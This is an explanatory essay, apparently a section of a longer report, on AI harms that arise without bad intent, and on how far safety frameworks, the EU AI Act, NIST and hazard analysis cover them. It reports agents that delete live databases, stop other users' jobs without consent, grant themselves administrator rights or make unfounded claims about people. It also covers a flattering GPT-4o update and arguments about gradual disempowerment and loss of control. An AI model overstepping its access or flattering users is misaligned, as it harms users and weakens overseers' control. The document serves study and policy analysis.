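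The researchers started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used the language model GPT-5 to pick out 286 that had happened at work, and could match 214 of those to tasks in a survey. In the survey, 202 workers who knew the tasks well rated what they would want from an AI system on 12 pairs of traits, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. The researchers then used GPT-5 to judge from news reports whether the system had shown the trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would probably have happened anyway.

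By this method, 83% of the incidents stemmed from a mismatch. Workers most often wanted systems that were precise, insightful or personal, but got ones that were basic, simple or general. The researchers also surveyed 197 developers, who preferred the trait that had caused the problem for 74% of the mismatched tasks, often because they valued speed and efficiency more than workers did.

The 83% probably overstates how often poor fit causes incidents, partly because checking 12 pairs of traits gives many chances to find a mismatch. If each pair had only a 14% chance of being judged a cause, independently of the others, at least one would turn up in about 84% of incidents (1 − 0.86¹²). The figure also includes ordinary errors, such as a legal research tool inventing court cases, which this measure counts as being too "imaginative". The developers in the survey had not necessarily built the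 systems in the incidents, so the 74% reflects what developers tend to want, not who was at fault.

The survey also asked only the people who do the work. A recruiter may like a program that sorts applications in seconds, while an applicant would prefer one that reads them properly. A tool that suits its users perfectly can therefore cause integration harm. But the gap between workers' and developers' preferences is useful evidence about what companies can foresee, because a company can ask its staff such questions before buying a tool.

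### Harms that appear only in the total

Suppose a thousand job-seekers each use an agent to send 200 tailored applications instead of ten. The number of jobs stays the same, so the average applicant's chances don't improve, and employers have 20 times as many applications to read. Every applicant has behaved sensibly, because anyone who sent only ten would be at a disadvantage.

If an action brings its user a benefit b and costs everyone together an amount c, shared equally among N people, the user gains whenever

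b > c / N

but the group as a whole loses whenever c > b. An extra application that is worth $1 to the sender and causes $5 of work for a thousand people costs the sender half a cent. The sender gains and the group loses $4. No single application does noticeable damage, so nobody would report one as an incident.

The employers may respond by buying software to screen the applications. If they all buy the same software, it can shut some qualified people out of every job. Suppose ten employers consider the same 1,000 qualified people. At first each uses its own method and wrongly rejects 8% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is about one in 90 billion. Then all ten buy the best model on the market, which wrongly rejects only 4%. Each employer has halved its errors, but all ten now reject the same 40 people.

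Real employers' errors are never fully independent, and one correction to a shared model helps everyone, but somebody has to notice the error first. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many agents share a weakness, their failures can look like agreement. An auditor who compares two of the employers would find that they reached the same decisions. An applicant with ten rejections might reasonably conclude that ten independent judges had found them unsuitable.

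*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how a group's results can change while its members' average behaviour stays the same. In one experiment, each agent in a group of nine requested resource A or an alternative, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers put a number in each agent's instructions, using the same number for all nine agents in some groups and a different number for each agent in others. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts and differed only in how the prompts were assigned to groups.

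Agents running on a model called Sol requested A 160 times when all agents in a group had the same number and 158 times when their numbers differed. But groups with the same number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. Sharing a number apparently led agents in the same group to make the same choice. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this. Different numbers also helped groups running on Gemini, but not those running on Haiku, which chose A every time.

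### One agent each or one for everyone

Those agents had no users with competing interests. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when several people send their own agents to use something they all share. The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

- Researchers share a budget for running jobs on an AI service, and the budget is too small for all of them.
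- Patients seek urgent appointments at a clinic with a full calendar.
- Programmers try to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline.
- Friends or colleagues arrange a group meal or trip.

In each setting, the researchers compared a single agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. These are the average results for two Claude models, as percentages of the best possible outcome:

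| Setting | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Software project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

In the group bookings, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent met such requests about twice as often as the teams did.

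The reasons differed between settings. In the research setting, more agents did nothing as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving another patient's routine appointment. This was considerate to that patient but missed the urgent patient's deadline.

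In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message was not yet in its context when it ordered. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings, 45.5% succeeded with no changes, and 73.1% succeeded with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Letting only one lead agent place the order made little difference.

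Some of the agents' actions may count as misbehaviour. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' research jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In more than half of the Claude teams' group-booking runs, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person. But Paliskara and colleagues do not show that these acts caused the poor results, and research teams whose agents interfered with one another usually scored higher.

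The single agent has one advantage in this comparison, because it sees everyone's request at once. It may also drop one person's job to raise the total, and that person might reasonably have preferred their own agent. Separate agents do not necessarily do worse. With clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and finish before ending the call, Opus 5's clinic teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, though only the teams received the new instructions. Such instructions require someone with authority over all the agents, and strangers who share a booking system may have no such person.

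### An argument that the total could be catastrophic

No experiment can show whether harms of this kind could ruin humanity's prospects, so researchers have to rely on argument. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave an early account in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to a human extinction that no single person or machine causes. In one, competitive pressure to produce drives automated companies to trade with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without any outside company.

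Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that depends little on who carries out which part. If one company withdraws from the production web, a competitor takes its place. Critch gives wars and economies as more obvious examples. Such processes are one source of structural risk.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a fuller argument. It needs no sudden leap in AI's abilities and no AI system that plans to seize power. In outline, it has six premises:

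1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, cooperation and ideas.
2. AI will become able to supply nearly all of these better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI, even if many of those in charge have doubts.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
5. When people lose influence in one area, they become less able to defend it in the others.
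6. Eventually people will be unable to reverse the process, and may lack the resources they need to live well or even to survive.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of the argument presented at a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a state that is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. Some existing states are funded mainly by oil and depend much less on their citizens' work than others do, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the oil wealth can survive it. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and taxes them heavily, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither their work nor their taxes.

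The fifth premise explains why the loss might be hard to stop. The AI that lets a state do without its citizens' taxes could also give it great influence over what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

### Whether institutions would adapt

People usually react when a technology hurts them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. These scenarios leave out protest, political conflict, regulation and changes in what people think of AI, so they depict a society that slides into disaster almost without opposition.

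Such feedback can work. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. It works less well when many people are each harmed a little, because few of them have enough at stake to complain. In Chicago, the evaluation that measured the gunfire detector's effect on emergency calls came eight years after the detector was introduced.

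Defenders of the argument can also reply that past resistance worked because the people resisting were needed. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, and a government may fall if its soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. According to the second premise, AI will remove this leverage. The objection is therefore strongest if people react early, while employers and governments still depend on them.

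People on both sides cite the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends the money, so someone can keep formal power long after losing real power. Sceptics answer that kings lost their power through rebellions and executions, which were obvious at the time.

Jedlička does not conclude that the outcome will be good. People may react to the mere expectation of very powerful AI, and the resulting conflict could be more disruptive than the technology itself. That would make a smooth decline less likely, but the outcome could still be very bad.

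### Whether aligned AI would warn its users

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if AI systems do what their users want, people can ask them what would happen under various arrangements and avoid those in which everyone would lose control. Greenblatt does not think this requires much cooperation, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power.

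One of the paper's authors accepted this as a good objection but replied that people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". The inequality for shared costs shows why. A company that has been warned knows how large c is, but it still bears only c / N. If replacing its managers with AI saves more than that, it will go ahead unless it can reach an agreement with its competitors. Another participant argued that companies may not have time to take advice if AI systems can do in seconds what a human meeting does in hours.

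Steven Byrnes doubted that advice would help people who don't want to hear it. An assistant that follows someone's preferences may also follow their preference to avoid awkward questions. If half the officials in a government ask their assistants how to change a harmful rule, and the other half ask how to apply it without being embarrassed, the rule could survive.

Kulveit expects most powerful AI systems to work for companies and governments, which look after people's interests less well than they seem to. A government's AI might tell a citizen that the political system needs radical reform and then refuse to help reform it, because its instructions forbid it to undermine the government.

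The objection shows that disempowerment would be unlikely to take everyone by surprise, but it is a less convincing reason to think people could prevent it, especially those who have no vote on a company's board.

### Whether the argument assumes misaligned AI

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds that the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. Both are familiar dangers and would not need a new category. A commenter on the original paper argued that if AI runs the companies, their shareholders should still receive the profits and be able to spend them, so the argument needs an account of how the shareholders lose control. The commenter asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible, and did not think the paper had provided one.

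The reply depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means serving humanity's considered interests, then disempowerment implies misalignment almost by definition. But a tax authority's model could do everything the authority wants while the authority slowly stops caring what citizens think. That model would be behaving properly by the narrower standard used for agents that delete files, because it would not have acted against its developer or user. Aligning each system with its own user therefore does not guarantee that their combined effect will be good for everybody.

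Davidson's other possibility, power in the hands of a few people, is harder to classify. If those people set out to take control, that may be misuse. But one of the paper's authors suggests that the slower the change, the harder it is to tell a power grab from an ordinary effort to keep up with competitors. A company that buys its rivals to survive might end up with enormous power that nobody planned to give it.

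The argument is more persuasive about most people losing influence than about everyone losing it. For most people to lose influence, AI only has to replace their labour while a minority keeps ownership. For everyone to lose it, the owners would also have to lose control of systems they have every reason to watch. Even if only most people lost influence, the loss could be permanent and very harmful, and it would require neither a malicious user nor a disobedient model.

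### How fast, and how likely

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. If they are right, workers and voters will keep their leverage for longer, and governments will have more time for the institutional reforms the three recommend. Slow change is compatible with Kulveit's argument, which is about a gradual process, but it would make the outcome easier to avoid if people use the time.

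Experts take several of these dangers seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 types of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. For each risk, the experts estimated the chance, by late 2030, of a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

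The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They rated dangerous AI capabilities as the most severe risk, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. Competition between developers or states had almost the same average severity and a 16.6% chance. They also ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe.

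The experts then considered a future in which people take practical steps to reduce the risks. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The last three can result from many ordinary decisions, without malicious users or misbehaving models. The experts considered AI's users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

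These figures are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment itself. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, so an event could meet the definition without affecting human control of society. Disempowerment could also take much longer than five years. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The experts had to spread their estimates over five levels of severity, and people tend to assign at least a little probability to every option on such a scale. That may help explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with precautions in place.

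## Which safety frameworks cover these harms

Experts hold developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and both have written rules for doing so. One way to compare the rules is to ask whether each would have made somebody look for these problems before anyone got hurt:

- a draft refill that the pharmacist approves because the earlier ones were right
- a request that leaves its limits unstated, such as the order to clear the refill queue
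- an import program that skips scanned letters, exactly as specified
- a pharmacy branch opposite a hospital, where the software does not suit the customers

The leading developers' safety frameworks would not have covered these harms. The EU's AI Act might have covered them for some systems. The American government's main framework recommends asking most of the right questions, but it is voluntary.

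### Frameworks for severe risks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Most of these policies rely on thresholds. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and adds protections once a model has the ability or comes close.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". By catastrophic risks Anthropic means the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In the version in effect since July 2026, four developments call for stronger protections:

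- AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- AI can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely.
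- AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

For the first of these, Anthropic's protections include software that screens for dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and security controls. Anthropic also recommends measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow all of them if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

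The threshold for sabotage comes closest to covering harms that involve neither a malicious user nor a misbehaving model. It concerns systems that people rely on heavily, including those that somebody has "inadvertently" directed towards sabotage. But it applies only if the sabotage could raise the odds of a global catastrophe, so it doesn't cover harm from a pharmacist's trust in a drafting tool.

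OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

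OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already begun to rewrite the framework by August, when Constantin (2026) published *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described the protections for released models under the heading of misuse and misalignment.

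The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Its "critical capability levels" are the points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra protection. They cover models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation; models that could automate AI research; and models that might undermine human control.

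The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on models. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and their "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that can spread through the many products built on them. Developers who sign must always assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A developer might therefore have to consider what happens if millions of people trust a chatbot's medical advice too much, but it is unlikely to have to consider what a single pharmacy's import program leaves out.

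OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules, counts "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" as systemic. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company's high bar for severity may therefore also influence which risks it looks for under the European code.

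### Why many small errors stay below the threshold

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Suppose drafting assistants in pharmacies across a continent contribute to several thousand deaths over ten years. This would have a mixed record against the criteria:

| Criterion | Would the refill deaths meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Yes |
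| Severe: the harm reaches OpenAI's threshold | Only if OpenAI adds up separate deaths |
| Measurable: tests of ability closely track the potential for harm | Probably not |
| Net new: the outcome was not possible, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can remedy it | Probably not |

The deaths would fail the measurability test because they depend on how carefully people check the drafts. A model that scores better at drafting could even lead pharmacists to check less. The deaths might also fail the novelty test because pharmacists were refilling prescriptions from incomplete records long before they had AI. A chain that noticed the pattern after a year could tell its staff to ask customers about new drugs, so most of the harm would be neither immediate nor beyond remedy.

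These exclusions are deliberate. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention proportionate to their size, and that its wider safety work addresses many lesser harms. Anthropic likewise points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Both companies have also published documents on how their models should behave, and OpenAI's covers side effects and actions that are hard to reverse. The companies have not ignored ordinary harm, but a developer could fully comply with its frontier safety framework without examining such harm.

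### Whether safety is a property of the model

All these frameworks begin by testing models. In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this is often the wrong place to look. Their main example is a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away a password. The attacker can ask a model for an ordinary business message and add the malicious link or attachment later. The model receives a harmless request and produces harmless text. The argument runs roughly as follows:

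1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and what other safeguards exist.
2. The model usually lacks this information.
3. So a test of the model alone cannot establish that it is safe, and most defences have to be elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, but their argument is at least as strong when nobody intends harm. The same refill draft is correct for a patient whose record is complete and dangerous for one who has just come home from hospital with a new drug. Kapoor also contributed to *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, which describes a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of systems as of models. The proceedings treat "inappropriate deployments" as a separate type of harm, in which someone deploys an immature system, or a system's shortcomings hurt people because someone misunderstood how the model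 behaves.

The choice of model still matters. In the SEAM experiment, some models made most of the harmful bookings and others made almost none. But the same coding model overstepped far more often in some products than in others, so a company that wants to know how an agent will behave needs to test the model and the product together.

Defenders of the frontier frameworks can reply that developers should first deal with the severe risks that only they can control. Only the developer can protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft, or stop training a model that has become dangerous. If a stolen model helps someone build a biological weapon, no customer can undo the harm afterwards. But a pharmacy can ask its customers a question without the developer's help. Google DeepMind gives similar reasons for concentrating on misuse and misalignment.

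This is a good argument about priorities, but it does not justify leaving ordinary harm to deployers. Developers also control many things that affect the likelihood of ordinary harm, such as an agent's default permissions, the wording of its approval prompts, and whether it asks before a large deletion. A small company that buys the agent often can't change these, and may not realize that they need changing.

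### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act also has rules about how people use AI. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, as many medical devices do, or because of what people use it for, such as hiring, school admissions or credit scoring. The pharmacy's assistant might count as a medical device because it checks for drug interactions. An agent that maintains a company's database would normally not be high-risk, so these rules would not protect a European company from what happened to PocketOS, whose agent deleted its live database.

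Several of the Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Deployers must follow the instructions. If the provider states in them that the assistant is for pharmacies whose customers have stable prescriptions, a chain that installs it in a branch opposite a hospital is going against those instructions. If the brochure recommends it for every pharmacy, the provider also has to consider the risks in that branch.

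The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which in the Act means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't require a bad motive. If the instructions require pharmacists to check every draft against the patient's current drugs, the provider should expect some to stop doing so. It should arguably also expect other software to pass on incomplete records.

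Both the provider and the deployer have duties concerning human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Supervisors should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as it controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This last duty might cover the missing hospital letters, though a lawyer could dispute whether one missing drug makes a record unrepresentative.

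These duties are a start, but the trial with the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias is not enough to prevent it. A pharmacy chain could train its staff and give them authority to reject drafts, but still leave them ten seconds to review each one.

Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what could harm those people, who will supervise the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. This part of the Act is the most likely to reveal an unsuitable setting, because it makes deployers think about people who never chose the system. But the requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, and only to systems that are high-risk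 because of their use. A state school that buys software to select pupils would need an assessment, but a pharmacy chain whose assistant is a medical device would not.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. On the original timetable, the high-risk rules apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, the rules for a medical device like the pharmacy's assistant do not apply yet, and regulators have had little or no time to enforce the others.

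### NIST's voluntary framework, and the four cases compared

The American standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It has four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks, and give them the authority and training they need.
- Map: describe the setting, the intended users, the people affected, and any parts that come from other companies.
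- Measure: test the system, including under conditions like those in which people will use it.
- Manage: deal with the most important risks, monitor the system in use, and be ready to switch it off.

A chain that took the "map" function seriously would have asked how customers differ between its branches and where the assistant's records come from. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks. One concerns how people and AI systems work together, including over-reliance, and another concerns components from outside suppliers.

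The framework's breadth is also a weakness, because an organisation can write down that a pharmacist reviews every draft and treat oversight as settled without ever planting an error to see whether anyone catches it.

This table shows whether each framework would have made, or at least encouraged, somebody to look for the problem in each case:

| Framework | Where it applies | Over-trusted draft | Unstated limit | Failing pipeline | Unsuitable setting |
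|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Severe or catastrophic risks from the developer's own models | No | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, for developers who sign | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | High-risk systems only | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| NIST framework | Organisations that choose to use it | Encouraged | Partly | Encouraged | Encouraged |

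Harms that occur because a user left a limit unstated get the weakest coverage. The AI Act would require the provider of a high-risk system to consider vague requests if they were a foreseeable cause of harm, but most agents that edit files or manage databases are not high-risk. NIST encourages organisations to define what a system is for, but that does not settle what a user means by "clear the queue" on a given occasion.

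### A hazard analysis for an agent with a live database

None of these frameworks prescribes a method for finding faults in how parts interact when each part works correctly. Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding them, based on her view that accidents come from inadequate control. Suppose a car-rental company wants to let an agent maintain its booking software and access the live database.

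The analysts first agree on which losses to prevent. Here, customers could lose their bookings, strangers could see customers' private data, or the company could be unable to rent out cars. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss if other conditions were bad enough. One hazard is that the live records are gone and no usable copy exists. The analysts turn this hazard into a rule that the company must always have a copy that nobody can delete with the access needed to delete the database.

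Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set rules for the engineers. An engineer gives the agent its tasks and approves some of its actions. The agent sends commands to the company's cloud host, which carries them out if the agent's access token permits them. Information comes back as query results, error messages and the agent's summary of its work. Drawing the diagram can show that something is missing. For example, the agent may not be told which database is live, or the engineer's approval screen may show a command without its target.

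The analysts then take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways. For the agent's commands to delete data, they might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it is dangerous | The agent mistakes the live database for the practice copy and deletes it |
| The agent does not give it when it should | The agent leaves copies of customers' licences in a test system after the test |
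| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes old records before the backup has finished |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | A clean-up of one day's test data continues into real bookings |

They do the same for the people. For example, an engineer's approval is unsafe if the engineer doesn't know which database the command will affect, and an order to stop is unsafe if it arrives after the deletion.

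In the last step they work out what could cause each unsafe command. The agent might mistake the live database for the practice copy for several reasons:

- The two have similar names.
- The host's replies do not show which is live.
- The engineer asked for a fix without mentioning the practice copy.

The host might then carry out the deletion because a token issued for managing domain names also permits it. Staff may have left the token's permissions this broad because managers praise quick repairs. None of these causes requires a broken part or a misbehaving model.

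Each cause has a possible remedy, such as clearer labels, a narrower token or a day's delay before deletions become final. But PocketOS also kept its backups on the same storage volume as its database, which breaks the rule from the first step. The analysts could have found that problem before considering the agent.

Simon Mylius, who developed the incident-classification tool, tried the method on advanced AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), with a scenario from an existing safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Mylius listed unsafe control actions and traced how some of them might arise. This revealed causes that a less systematic analysis could miss, and Mylius suggests using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model tests. However, one scenario cannot show how many real accidents the method would prevent. Because the scenario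 concerned a model that might work against its developer, it is also only indirect evidence about well-behaved models.

STPA also has more general limits. It lists possible causes but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. The list grows quickly: 12 commands, four ways for each to be unsafe and five working conditions make 240 combinations. Mylius thinks language models could do more of this work. A harder problem for agents is that the analysis depends on a complete and accurate diagram. In the "meltdown" experiments, for example, an agent made itself administrator, which few analysts would have included in the diagram.

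### What to record when an agent causes harm

Since no analysis will anticipate everything, investigators need to learn from the accidents that do happen. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to do this for agents, based on methods from aviation and other dangerous industries. They look for causes in three places:

- System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
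- Contextual factors come from the particular job, including the task, the tools and the available information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, make a good decision or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

The car-rental company's agent could delete the live database for several reasons. It might overlook a label marking the database as live, a failure of observation. It might process the label but still treat the database as a copy, a failure of understanding. It might identify the database correctly but choose deletion over a safer repair. Or it might intend to delete one table but write a command that deletes them all. A clearer label would help with the first failure but do little about the last.

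System factors that each look like an improvement can cause problems together. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had full access to the model. The company later said that several changes had looked beneficial individually but might have contributed to the problem in combination.

Investigators need three kinds of information to test such explanations. Activity logs contain timestamped inputs and outputs for the model and the surrounding software, including the model's written reasoning. System documents identify the exact version and what had recently changed. Tool records show what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and what state the tool was in before and afterwards.

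Records like these could settle several disputes about past incidents. A log of the model's complete input would show whether Jason Lemkin's freeze order was still in that input when Replit's agent deleted the database. At PocketOS, the user's prompt would show whether anyone had confined the agent to the practice copy, and the tool records would show what the token permitted. At Amazon, similar records could show whether the two-person rule applied to the access Kiro inherited.

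The records often don't last long enough. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep no records. When a harm involves no violation, nothing flags the record for longer storage. If the patient connects her illness with the refill after two months, the log may already be deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's account. They acknowledge that complete logs contain private information and that no secure system yet exists for sharing them.

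Their three categories also leave out the person who approved the agent's action. The timestamps might show that the pharmacist spent two seconds on a draft, but an investigator would also want to know how many drafts he had seen that day, what was on his screen, and what would have happened if he had fallen behind. Human-factors investigators already ask these questions about pilots and nurses, so a good inquiry could combine the two approaches.

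### Which reports the law requires

Most public incident databases depend on journalists and volunteers, who rarely have access to logs. Regulators can demand logs, but only for incidents that fit the legal definition. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is two days for disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

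The definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning", so a provider cannot refuse to report merely because the software worked as designed. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls, one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, follows its specification and sends an ambulance too late. If the caller dies as a result, the provider would have to report it. The definition does not include near misses, so this duty would not apply if a dispatcher overruled the system just in time, even though the provider could learn much the same lesson. Separate, older reporting rules for medical devices would apply to the pharmacy's assistant if it counts as one.

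California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has a different focus. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

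The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition. An earlier version of that law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

A developer in California may have to report a deceptive model before it has hurt anyone, but not a well-behaved assistant that contributes to a patient's muscle damage. Companies' own investigations can have the same gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, includes guidelines for investigating misalignment incidents. Those guidelines would cover a deletion caused by a vague request and an access token with broad permissions only if someone had already decided that the model was misaligned.

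### What model benchmarks miss

A study from October 2026 suggests how much lies outside the model. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. They recorded one main failure for each:

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, organisations and the setting | 779 | 59% |
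| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or a technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest group includes 398 cases in which a system violated the norms of its setting, 227 in which an organisation broke rules or failed to govern a system properly, and 146 of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. In 2023, for example, Snap added a chatbot to an app that many children use, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of deployment. Others might call it a model failure, since a well-trained chatbot given the user's age could have avoided those topics.

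Two researchers coded the incidents and agreed only moderately on the type of failure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), so Jiao and colleagues call these results provisional. But the two disagreed most about distinctions within a group, such as whether a company had violated the norms of a setting or broken a rule, and those disagreements would not change the totals in the table.

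The largest group in the count includes deliberate rule-breaking, so the count doesn't show that 59% of harm to children arises without bad intent. Most of the incidents (1,143) came from the OECD's monitor of news reports, which is skewed towards sudden and shocking events. Jiao and colleagues expect slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, to be under-reported.

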